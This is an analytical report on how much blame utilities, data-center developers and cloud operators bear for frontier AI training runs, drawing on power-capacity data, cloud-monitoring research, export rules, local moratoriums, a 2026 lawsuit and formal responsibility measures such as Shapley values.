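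The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so labs prefer to put as many as possible on one campus. Companies have begun to link distant sites, but this is harder. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power the computing hardware at the largest sites can draw, in megawatts (MW). The table shows the ranking's three largest current sites and five largest planned ones.

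| Site | Company | Capacity in November 2026 | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | under 1,531 MW |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | under 824 MW | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | under 824 MW | 1,750 MW (2028) |
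| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | under 824 MW | 1,632 MW (2028) |

Cooling and other equipment typically add about a fifth to the power use of sites like New Carlisle, which would bring New Carlisle's total to about 1,240 MW. That is more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, and the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. About one in five of Epoch AI's estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

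Data centers now use about 4.5 percent of US electricity (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects that this share will reach 11.8 percent by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. As with ASML's orders, their share of growth is much larger, at half of the increase in US electricity demand in 2025 (Bove, 2026, *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year came*). None of these figures separates AI from other computing.

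New power plants can't connect to the grid quickly enough to keep up with demand. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) shows that a typical American project finished in 2008 took 22 months to go from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, while one finished in 2024 took 55 months. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts the median at 4.8 years (about 58 months) for the first half of 2026.

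Data centers buy power rather than sell it, so they aren't in that queue, but they still wait for lines and substations. The developer Vantage learned that Dominion Energy, the utility in Loudoun County, Virginia, couldn't supply one of Vantage's campuses until 2040. Vantage now runs the campus on gas turbines around the clock, and neighbors have complained for months about the noise and fumes (All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026)).

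Many developers plan to do the same. The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned data centers would have their own power supply, mostly gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI campuses go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a lab racing its competitors is reluctant to wait in a five-year queue.

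### Essential at one site or everywhere

A utility with a legal monopoly has 100 percent of the market in its territory, so it would score 10,000 on the HHI, the same as ASML. Akimitsu argues that a concentration figure is informative when the market's boundary lies where substitution becomes hard. The market for EUV lithography is the whole world. But a lab that hasn't yet chosen a site can choose among many utilities, and a refusal in Virginia may only send it to Texas. Texas connects power projects about two years faster than the rest of the country, according to a document from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee.

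Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab loses its preferred site but has ten others in mind, each with a 20 percent chance of being ready in time. The replaceability formula gives

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

so the lab would probably find a site. If something reduced each chance to 5 percent, the result would be

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

One utility's refusal has little effect, but an equipment shortage could have a large effect by making every site harder to use. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. They resemble ASML more than any utility does, although smaller engines, fuel cells and solar panels with batteries can partly replace their turbines.

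A utility becomes much harder to replace once the campus is built. Nobody can move a 1,000 MW data center, and finding that much power from another source could take many months. Unlike ASML and TSMC, the utility could stop a training run within seconds by cutting the power.

### The utility's duty to serve

American law generally doesn't let a utility choose its customers. In return for its monopoly, a utility must serve every customer in its territory at rates that a state regulator approves. Virginia's statute requires "reasonably adequate service" for any person or company along the utility's lines that wants it. Even if Dominion's executives decided that frontier training was reckless, they couldn't lawfully turn away a lab that paid its bills and met the technical conditions. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, a utility compelled in this way deserves almost no blame for connecting a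 lab, however essential the electricity is and however much the utility knows.

Utilities often want these customers, however. A regulated utility earns an approved return on the lines and power plants it builds, so a huge new customer usually increases its profit. In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that having no alternative excuses people only if that is why they acted. A gunman's threat is a poor excuse for a robbery that the thief was already willingly committing. By this reasoning, the duty to serve excuses a reluctant utility better than one that recruits data centers. It would still be unreasonable to demand that an eager utility refuse, because the law doesn't allow it to.

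The duty also leaves utilities some control over timing and terms. Before the county's November vote on a Dominion substation, Dominion agreed to supply the Vantage campus in about two years, roughly 12 years sooner than planned. The new substation may free up some of that power, but engineering alone probably doesn't explain why the date moved so far during a negotiation. In 2023 AEP Ohio stopped signing contracts with new data centers around Columbus because its lines were full. Two years later the state regulator let it charge large data centers for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less.

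Both utilities were dealing with ordinary problems of capacity and cost. A condition about AI safety would need a regulator's approval, and perhaps a new law. A utility that shared the critics' worries could ask for such a condition and avoid offering labs favors that the law doesn't require.

Companies that build gas plants for a single campus usually have no legal duty to serve it. They sign private contracts, which they can decline. When a developer gives up on the grid and orders its own turbines, its power comes from a company that chose to supply it rather than a utility that had to, so the company has a much weaker excuse than the utility would.

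### Developers choose their tenants

Developers find land, arrange power and put up buildings for someone else to use, though some cloud operators build for themselves. Lenders usually want a signed lease before they finance a large project, so the developer knows its tenant before construction is far along. The developer Crusoe built the Abilene campus for the cloud operator Oracle, which provides the computing power to OpenAI.

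A developer that builds to a tenant's specification can use part of the component maker's defense. That defense is strong if the developer provides a plain shell with a power connection, but weaker if its engineers plan the cooling and electrical systems around one lab's accelerators.

American law on landlords may fit developers better. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a landlord can be liable for a tenant's nuisance if, when signing the lease, the landlord had reason to know about the activity and should have known it would necessarily involve the nuisance. A landlord who leases land for a quarry, knowing that the blasting will crack the neighbors' walls, may therefore be liable, while one who rents a workshop to a blacksmith isn't liable merely because the blacksmith turns out to be careless. Critics of frontier training think it resembles the quarry, because they consider it dangerous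 even when the lab is careful.

Developers are easy to replace before construction, since many companies compete to lease data centers to AI labs. If one developer refused a lab, it would probably delay the lab by less than the two years it takes to build a new campus. But a developer has considerable leverage just before it signs a lease, when the tenant wants a building quickly and the terms are still open. It could require outside safety reviews as a condition of the lease. After signing, it may have to wait a decade or more to negotiate new terms.

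### What utilities and developers know

A utility has to know how much power a campus needs and when. It may not know who will use the computers, because its customer can be the developer or a company set up for that one project. But the pattern of demand can hint at what the computers are doing. During training, tens of thousands of chips can pause and restart together. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that this made a data center's power use swing by tens of megawatts at once. A utility that sees such swings can reasonably suspect training, though batteries on the site can smooth them out before the utility sees them.

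The developer usually knows the tenant and what kind of hardware is coming. Neither the developer nor the utility can be sure how a lab will divide a campus between training new models and running finished ones. The user can also change. SpaceX's AI division built Colossus 1 for its own models, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user, so the utility there came to power a different lab without making a new decision.

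Local officials sometimes know less than the developer or the utility because developers ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. In September, Eugene, Oregon, banned city employees from signing such agreements for data centers (Urbano, 2026, *Data Centers*).

Developers are more responsible than utilities in most cases because they choose their tenants and broadly know what those tenants plan to do. A utility may be harder to replace at a given site, but it has little choice about whom it serves.

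### Local moratoriums in 2026

Local governments also control whether a campus gets built. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). On July 14, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, which covers new data centers needing more than 50 MW (Data Center Watch 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). The same month, Prince William County, Virginia, voted 8–0 against a campus of nearly 2,000 acres (WTOP, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*).

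Neighboring Loudoun County has the country's best-known cluster of data centers, which brings in about $1 billion a year in taxes. Until March 2025 the county had to approve any data center that met its rules in certain zones. In July 2026 its board asked staff to study a pause. The county attorney warned that Virginia law allows moratoriums only in narrow circumstances, such as a water crisis, and that a pause probably couldn't stop projects that need only staff approval (Venable, *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*, 2026).

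The board still voted in September to pause new applications, as the trade publication DCD reported, and did so again on November 17. EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación de nuevos* (2026) gives the November vote as 7–1 with one abstention and the length of the pause as 12 months, but Yurrita's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (2026) gives 10. The pause also covers substations, though the board may make exceptions to keep the grid reliable. On December 4, Key's *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* (2026) reported lawsuits over two applications that the county had rejected.

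### Whether the reasons matter

These governments acted mostly because of electricity bills, land, water, noise and air pollution. New York's order, for example, gives officials time to study the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. None of them paused construction because a model might cause a catastrophe.

A rejected campus stays unbuilt whatever the county's reason, but the reason determines what the developer must do to win approval. If the county is worried about electricity bills, the developer can pay for grid upgrades, which New York plans to require of large developers. If the county is worried about water, the developer can use a different cooling system. In either case, the lab can then train the model it had planned. A county that objected to the training itself would be much harder to satisfy.

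The reasons for a pause also influence which projects it covers. A government worried about future strain on the grid or water supply can let existing projects finish. Lima, Ohio, exempted a Google data center already under construction from its 18-month moratorium, and Loudoun's stricter 2025 rules exempted 23 projects already in development. None of the six sites in the table is in Virginia or New York. Even a lab that hoped to build in Loudoun would probably not be affected by the pause before late 2028, given how long the fastest campuses take to build.

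Many local refusals could together slow AI training by making the remaining sites more expensive. But frontier labs can pay more than most for those sites, so ordinary cloud customers might run short of computing capacity first. Refusals can also push developers toward on-site gas power, which gives neighbors more of the noise and fumes they objected to.

The law may partly explain why the objections are so local. Virginia counties have only the powers that the state grants them, and a zoning board that rejected a data center because of the risks of AI models would probably lose in court. Some residents may worry about AI itself but talk about water because a board can act on that. A developer therefore can't cite a board's approval as a judgment on frontier training, any more than ASML can cite an export license.

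## Assessing cloud operators and companies that also train models

After a developer builds a data center campus and a utility connects it, a cloud operator usually runs the computers. The operator deals directly with the lab that decides to train a model. It can also halt a training run within minutes by closing the lab's account, which ASML, TSMC and Nvidia can't do. How much responsibility this gives the operator depends partly on what it can tell about the run and how soon the lab could continue elsewhere.

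### What a cloud operator can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues worked out what operators can learn about a customer without reading its code or data. They drew on privacy policies and six interviews with commercial operators.

| Record | Why the operator has it | What it can reveal | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | To open and bill the account | Who is renting | Often |
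| Number and type of chips, hours of use | To bill the customer | The largest run the customer could have carried out | Hardly |
| Power use, traffic between machines | To keep the cluster working | Whether the chips are working together on one job | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | To improve performance (only some operators collect it) | Whether the job looks like training | Partly, in the same way |
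| Code, data and settings | Operators normally can't inspect these | What the model is learning | |

The billing records alone set an upper limit on the size of a run:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab rents 50,000 accelerators for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches 40 percent of that:

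50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 10²⁶

The executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. But a lab with enough chip-hours for one training run of that size could instead use them for ten smaller runs, or to answer customers' questions with a finished model.

Power use and network traffic help to distinguish training a model from serving it to the public. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. A model that serves the public exchanges data with the internet all day. In research they cite, a program trained on such measurements distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy.

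Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if the operator has to report what it finds to a regulator. Suppose a cloud runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are frontier training, and the program errs 5 percent of the time in both directions. It flags 19 of the 20, but also 49 of the other 980, so the share of flagged jobs that really are frontier training is only

19 ÷ (19 + 49) ≈ 28 percent

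An operator can avoid most of these false alarms by first checking how many connected accelerators a customer rents, because very few rent tens of thousands.

### What it cannot infer

The operator can't learn from any of these records what data the lab is using, whether the lab has tested the model for dangerous abilities, or what the model will be able to do. Critics of frontier training can object to a run without these details, but an operator that wanted to help only careful labs would need them.

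When a lab rents a whole building as a dedicated cluster and controls the software on the machines, the operator may lose access to measurements from individual chips, but it still has data from the power meters, network equipment and invoices.

The signs of training also change over time. Late in training, a model now often produces many answers and learns from the good ones, which can look partly like serving customers.

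A customer could also disguise a run. Ansari says that nobody has systematically tested these programs against customers who are trying to fool them, and that they become less accurate when a customer spreads a run over several clouds. Power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, classifying work by its power use is likely to be difficult when a government is hiding it. These are serious problems for catching smugglers or enforcing a treaty, but they hardly affect what Microsoft knows about OpenAI, which announces its data centers publicly in press releases.

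Privacy terms limit what an operator can see more than technology does. According to Heim and colleagues, operators don't open customers' data without permission unless the law requires it or they need to in order to keep the cluster working. Some chips now enforce this privacy with confidential computing, which hides code and data from the operator while a job runs. The same technique could let a lab prove a single fact, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this in ordinary use. But an operator that has promised not to inspect a lab's data can still ask the lab about its precautions, so the promise is a poor excuse for knowing nothing about them.

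### Identification rules and contract terms

Banks have to know who their customers are, and some people want a similar rule for cloud operators. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American operators verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train large models. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the proposal as not enacted. Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The rule wouldn't have covered American labs.

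A rule on Chinese customers took effect on November 19, 2026. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, a company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each. Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February to get a license.

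The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is in one of these places, so an operator in Singapore now has a strong reason to find out who owns its large customers. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing buyers from getting around chip restrictions, and the rule does not cover an American lab's largest training run.

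The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two House members introduced in June, would let cloud operators voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said companies needed "legal clarity" to report bad actors, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). If he is right, some operators may be keeping quiet now because they aren't sure they are allowed to report.

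Cloud operators control how customers use their compute mostly through contracts. They commonly reserve the right to suspend customers that break their usage rules, and Heim and colleagues suggest adding safety conditions to those rules. The largest labs negotiate their contracts privately, so outsiders generally can't tell whether an operator has reserved the right to pause a training run for safety reasons.

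### How Microsoft learned what a customer was doing

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from a customer because of how the customer was using them. On August 6 the Guardian and two partner publications had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, which found preliminary evidence supporting the report, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services.

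Smith said that Microsoft never opened the customer's files. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* quotes him as saying that the reviewers used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. So an operator can learn a good deal about end use, and act on it, while keeping its promise of privacy.

However, Microsoft looked into the matter because journalists had published a story, and Smith's announcement came 50 days after that story. A frontier training run can finish in about three months, so an operator that waits for press reports of a dangerous run may act when most of the run is over.

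The withdrawal may also have done little to stop the surveillance. Within days of the first story, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon didn't respond to a request for comment, according to extracts from the Guardian published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups called on Microsoft to suspend all business contributing to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies.

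The comparison with AI labs is limited because Smith could point to existing terms that forbid using Microsoft's services for mass surveillance of civilians. Training a frontier model breaks no comparable term, since it is what the lab is paying for. An operator that wanted the right to stop a training run would have to negotiate it first, ideally before building the cluster.

### How long a refusal would delay a lab

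Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible because operators already do it. An operator can also act less drastically by giving the customer fewer chips, or by pausing one job until the customer provides some evidence of safety.

The leading labs use several clouds, which makes them hard to stop in this way. In late 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing power from Amazon while continuing to use Microsoft and Oracle. The same month Anthropic, which already used Amazon and Google, committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. It has since become the user of SpaceX's Colossus 1 as well. If one supplier backs out before signing a contract, a lab can probably get most of what it needs from the others.

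Losing a cloud in the middle of a run is more serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run takes 90 days on 100,000 accelerators at one cloud, and that the lab also rents 40,000 equally good accelerators at a smaller one. If the larger cloud cancels before the run starts, the run takes

90 × 100,000 ÷ 40,000 = 225 days

which is a delay of 135 days, or about 0.37 years. If it cancels halfway through, the lab can resume from its latest saved copy of the model. The remaining 45 days of work then take about 113, for a delay of 68.

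The real delay could easily be longer, because the smaller cloud's chips are probably busy serving customers and software written for Google's chips needs changes before it runs well on Amazon's. During a shortage, another provider may not have room. Marciniak adds that moving is costly even when there is room, because customers adapt their data, security procedures and staff skills to one company's systems.

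Even with these additions, the delay is likely to be months, compared with a decade for ASML. The shorter delay reduces a cloud operator's contribution to the training run, but its closeness to the run and knowledge of it increase its blame. An operator that builds a cluster for a named lab, knows that the lab will train on it and was free to decline deserves substantial blame if the training is morally wrong. It deserves more blame than a utility that was required to connect the building.

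A short delay can also help if a lab's own tests reveal something alarming during a training run and its managers carry on. A cloud operator that paused the run for a few weeks could give a regulator or an outside reviewer time to investigate. ASML can't do this, because refusing to sell a machine doesn't affect a run already under way. The operator's power to stop a run is therefore most useful in an emergency, and the operator has a stronger duty to prepare for one than one might expect from how easily a lab could replace it.

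### Privacy and reliable service

Hospitals, banks and newspapers keep their records in the cloud, and they need to trust that the operator won't read those records or cut off their service because its managers disapprove of something. An operator that monitored every customer to catch a few AI labs would do a lot of harm. This is a better argument for neutrality than the claim that the operator can't choose its customers.

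Privacy is a reason not to monitor every customer, but checks on frontier training don't require that. Heim and colleagues would apply them only to customers with enough computing power to build a frontier model. These are large companies, and privacy law generally protects information about people more strictly than information about companies. The checks could still expose secrets, since detailed measurements from individual chips could reveal something about a customer's data. An operator can reduce this risk by using only the chip counts, hours and power figures it already has.

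Reliability is a harder problem because a lab may use one cloud account both to train models and to serve its existing ones. If the operator closes the account, it also cuts off the people who use those models, some of whom may rely on them at work. These users have done nothing wrong, even on the critics' view of training.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how an operator could divide its accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry questions and answers, but not the constant exchange of results that a large training run needs. The operator would need control of the building but no access to the lab's code. A cloud that didn't want to help with training could rent out such groups and let the lab continue serving its customers.

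### Google as a lab and as a supplier

When Google trains its own Gemini models, it can't use the defenses available to other suppliers. It can't say that somebody else decided to use its compute for training, because it made that decision itself. It also can't say that it made only a component, or plead ignorance, because it knows as much about the run as anyone does. If frontier training is wrong, Google is directly responsible for doing it, not just for supplying the compute.

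Google also supplies compute to Anthropic. Anthropic decides whether to train its models, so one can assess Google's role in them much like that of any other cloud operator. Google is replaceable within months or perhaps a year or two, is very close to the training run in the supply chain, and is well informed about the run's scale.

Google competes with Anthropic and would gain if Anthropic's training runs were late, so it has a reason to find safety problems that aren't there. But it has also invested in Anthropic and sells chips, so it gains when Anthropic trains more and has a reason to overlook real problems. Heim and colleagues worry mainly that clouds will be too lenient. They argue that a cloud and a lab with close financial ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", and they recommend extra outside scrutiny and a scheme for whistleblowers.

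If Google refused to supply Anthropic with compute on safety grounds, the best check on its motives would be whether it applied the same condition to Gemini. Training a similar model with weaker precautions would make its stated reason look like a pretext. The refusal would reduce the total amount of frontier training only if the accelerators went to other work, such as weather forecasting, rather than to Gemini.

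Google could not excuse its sales to Anthropic by saying that it would otherwise have used the chips to train Gemini, and that the sales therefore add nothing to frontier training. Like ASML's defense of selling each machine, this excuse fails because the replacement would come from the same company.

Google is a cloud operator for its rival Anthropic, so it can see roughly when Anthropic's training runs begin and how large they are, which is valuable commercial information. If governments asked cloud operators to check on labs, Google would have an official reason to look at this information more closely. It would need to keep such records from the people who plan Gemini, and preferably have an outside body do the checking.

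Google's cloud business can't claim ignorance of AI's dangers just because it keeps customers' secrets separate. Google's researchers study those dangers, and the head of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Google's general knowledge of frontier models counts in judging its sales, even though what it knows about Anthropic's next model should stay with the few people who need it.

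### Why the roles should not be averaged

It is tempting to give a company like Google a single grade somewhere between a lab's and a supplier's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training one's own frontier models deserves 90 points of blame out of 100 and renting chips to another lab deserves 30. If Google uses half of its computing power for each, the weighted average is

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60

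Now suppose Google keeps training exactly as before but triples the computing power it rents to other labs. A quarter of the new total goes to its own models:

0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30 = 45

Google's grade would improve even though it would be doing everything it did before and helping other labs more, a result that no sensible measure of responsibility should produce.

An assessor should give separate verdicts on a company's conduct as a lab and as a compute supplier, because averaging them hides what the company ought to do in each role. As a lab, Google can decide not to start a training run. As a supplier, it can set conditions, pause a customer's cluster or decline to renew a contract. Doing well in one role doesn't make up for doing badly in the other, just as a surgeon who operates carelessly isn't excused by having lent good instruments to a colleague.

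### Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX

| Company | Models it trains | Rival labs it has agreed to supply | Accelerators it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Anthropic | Mostly its own |
| Amazon | Nova | Anthropic, OpenAI | Its own and Nvidia's |
| Microsoft | MAI | OpenAI, Anthropic | Mostly Nvidia's, some of its own |
| SpaceX | Grok | Anthropic | Mostly Nvidia's |

Amazon matters more as a supplier than as a lab. It has invested in Anthropic and built the New Carlisle campus for it, and outsiders pay much less attention to Amazon's own models. If those models aren't among the most capable of their time, the critics' premise doesn't apply to them, and Amazon's responsibility comes almost entirely from what it does for other labs.

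Microsoft is in a similar position but has closer ties to its main customer. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 percent of its for-profit company. As a part-owner, Microsoft profits from the success of OpenAI's models, whereas an ordinary cloud provider gets paid whether or not a customer's model is any good. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, this raises the factor for shared purpose, which adds to the blame for helping. Ownership may also give Microsoft ways to influence OpenAI that an ordinary supplier lacks. Microsoft's own models need a separate verdict, which will matter more if Microsoft uses more of its planned capacity to train them.

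SpaceX seems most similar to Google because it trains its own models and also supplies a direct competitor. Its AI division trains Grok at Colossus 2, and it rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic. If it hadn't rented out Colossus 1, it might have continued to train there itself, but that doesn't excuse SpaceX any more than it excuses Google.

All four companies compete with Anthropic and have also agreed to supply it. None could stop Anthropic for long by acting alone, and each could expect its refusal to benefit the other three.

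### The lawsuit of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco and asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists seven defendants because the groups sued two SpaceX entities and also named the OpenAI Foundation. No court had ruled when that article reported the case.

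None of the defendants is only a supplier. Google and SpaceX rent computing power to a rival, but the plaintiffs object to what those two companies do as labs. The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, and the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft aren't defendants.

The list of defendants doesn't show that the plaintiffs consider suppliers innocent. Amazon and Microsoft train models too, so the list doesn't divide labs neatly from suppliers. The complaint quotes warnings from the defendants' own executives, and the plaintiffs may have chosen the companies they had the best quotations against. Suing a supplier would also be harder, because they would have to show both that the training was unlawful and that the supplier was liable for helping with it. If the plaintiffs win everything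 they ask for, Google will have to stop developing new models, but its cloud could keep renting accelerators to any lab they didn't sue.

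## Dividing responsibility among suppliers who are all necessary

The suit of November 2026 names seven defendants, but a training run has many more contributors. Dividing 100 percent of the responsibility among them would let ASML reduce its own blame by pointing out how many suppliers the run needed, since each company added to the list would leave less for the others.

Zimmerman argued in 1985 that a person can be fully responsible for an outcome without being solely responsible for it. Kaiserman uses the term "pie fallacy" for the assumption that one person's responsibility reduces another's. On their view, how responsible people are depends on what they did, how freely they did it, what they could foresee, and how their act led to the outcome.

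### Three assassinations

Kaiserman tests the idea on three cases adapted from Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*. In the first, a lone assassin shoots and kills a victim. In the second, two assassins who don't know about each other shoot at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill the victim. In the third, two assassins again shoot at the same moment, but the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit.

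When either bullet is enough to kill, Kaiserman thinks each assassin is just as responsible as the lone one. The other gunman's presence doesn't weaken the link between an assassin's own bullet and the death. If there were only a fixed amount of responsibility to divide, each assassin would have less, so this case alone refutes that idea.

Zimmerman reaches the same verdict about the hardy victim, but Kaiserman doesn't. He holds that each bullet only contributed to the death, so each assassin is less than fully responsible for it. This view doesn't commit the pie fallacy, because an assassin would be no more responsible if the other bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself. In that case, nobody would bear the rest of the responsibility.

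Zimmerman replies that the effect of every shot depends on something else, if only the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and he sees no reason to treat a second bullet differently. Kaiserman answers that the missing vest is a normal background condition while the other bullet is a cause, a distinction he also draws for intervening agents.

ASML and TSMC resemble the hardy victim's assassins, since neither could make an accelerator alone. If Kaiserman is right, each is somewhat less responsible for a training run than a single company that did everything would be. But they may be no less blameworthy. Kaiserman allows that the assassins may be equally blameworthy in all three cases, because they had no control over how hardy the victim was. ASML knows that its machines are useless without a chipmaker, and it sells them to one.

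### One example, two measures

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number for each contributor:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

A contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contributor. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote decides the result, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch first, so N is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

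Leaving out Nvidia and all other suppliers, suppose a run needs both ASML and TSMC, and two clouds supply the lab although either would be enough. The run can't happen without ASML or without TSMC, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The run can go ahead without Cloud A because Cloud B is enough. It would depend on Cloud A after one change, the removal of Cloud B, so Cloud A's degree is 1/2, and so is Cloud B's by the same reasoning. The four degrees add up to 3, which is no problem if responsibility isn't a fixed total to be divided among the suppliers.

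Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, do add up to a fixed total. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a party's Shapley value as the average of its marginal contributions. To calculate it here, we suppose that the four companies join one at a time, in each of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. In every order, the last company to join completes the set that the run needs.

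Cloud A completes the set only if ASML and TSMC have already joined and Cloud B hasn't. That happens in two orders:

- ASML, TSMC, Cloud A, Cloud B
- TSMC, ASML, Cloud A, Cloud B

Cloud A and Cloud B each have a share of 2/24, or 1/12. ASML completes the set in the six orders where it joins last and the four where it joins third, after TSMC and one of the clouds. Its share is therefore 10/24, or 5/12, and TSMC's is the same.

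The two measures differ more as the number of necessary suppliers grows. With m necessary suppliers and two interchangeable clouds, each necessary supplier's Shapley value is (m + 3) ÷ ((m + 1)(m + 2)), and each cloud's is 1 ÷ ((m + 1)(m + 2)).

| Necessary suppliers | 1/(N+1): each necessary supplier | 1/(N+1): each cloud | Shapley: each necessary supplier | Shapley: each cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
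| ASML and TSMC | 1 | 1/2 | 5/12 (0.42) | 1/12 (0.08) |
| Zeiss as well | 1 | 1/2 | 3/10 (0.30) | 1/20 (0.05) |
| Trumpf as well | 1 | 1/2 | 7/30 (0.23) | 1/30 (0.03) |
| Ten in all | 1 | 1/2 | 13/132 (0.10) | 1/132 (0.01) |

ASML does the same thing in every row. Its Shapley value also depends on how the supply chain is divided into companies. If ASML sold off Cymer, its light-source maker, the two companies' combined value would be 0.60, compared with 0.42 for ASML alone, even though they would be building the same machines.

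### Blame and bills

The Shapley value suits a bill well because a bill has a fixed total. Suppose governments charged these suppliers $120 million a year for inspecting training clusters. ASML and TSMC would pay $50 million each, and the two cloud providers would pay $10 million each. If Zeiss also had to contribute, the three necessary suppliers would pay $36 million each and the cloud providers $6 million each. It is fair for the others to pay less when another supplier shares the bill.

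Blame doesn't work like that, because learning that Zeiss also helped is no reason to blame ASML less. The 1/(N+1) measure avoids this problem, but Chockler and Halpern point out that it ignores a person's intentions and alternatives. It also ignores knowledge, so they define blame separately, as the expected degree of responsibility given what the person knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the rest have 0, but each has blame of 1/10. Likewise, a cloud operator that thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a second cloud will join would have blame of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2, or 0.75.

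Kaiserman thinks this measure repeats the original mistake in a new form. It gives an assassin 1/2 when either bullet would have killed and 1 when both were necessary, which reverses his own ranking. He has a point about the clouds, since a cloud that trained half of a model doesn't become half as responsible because the other cloud had spare capacity. The number is more useful as a measure of how much the outcome depended on a company's choice. It still isn't a probability, though, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns, and *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* suggests that such numbers may be useful only for ranking.

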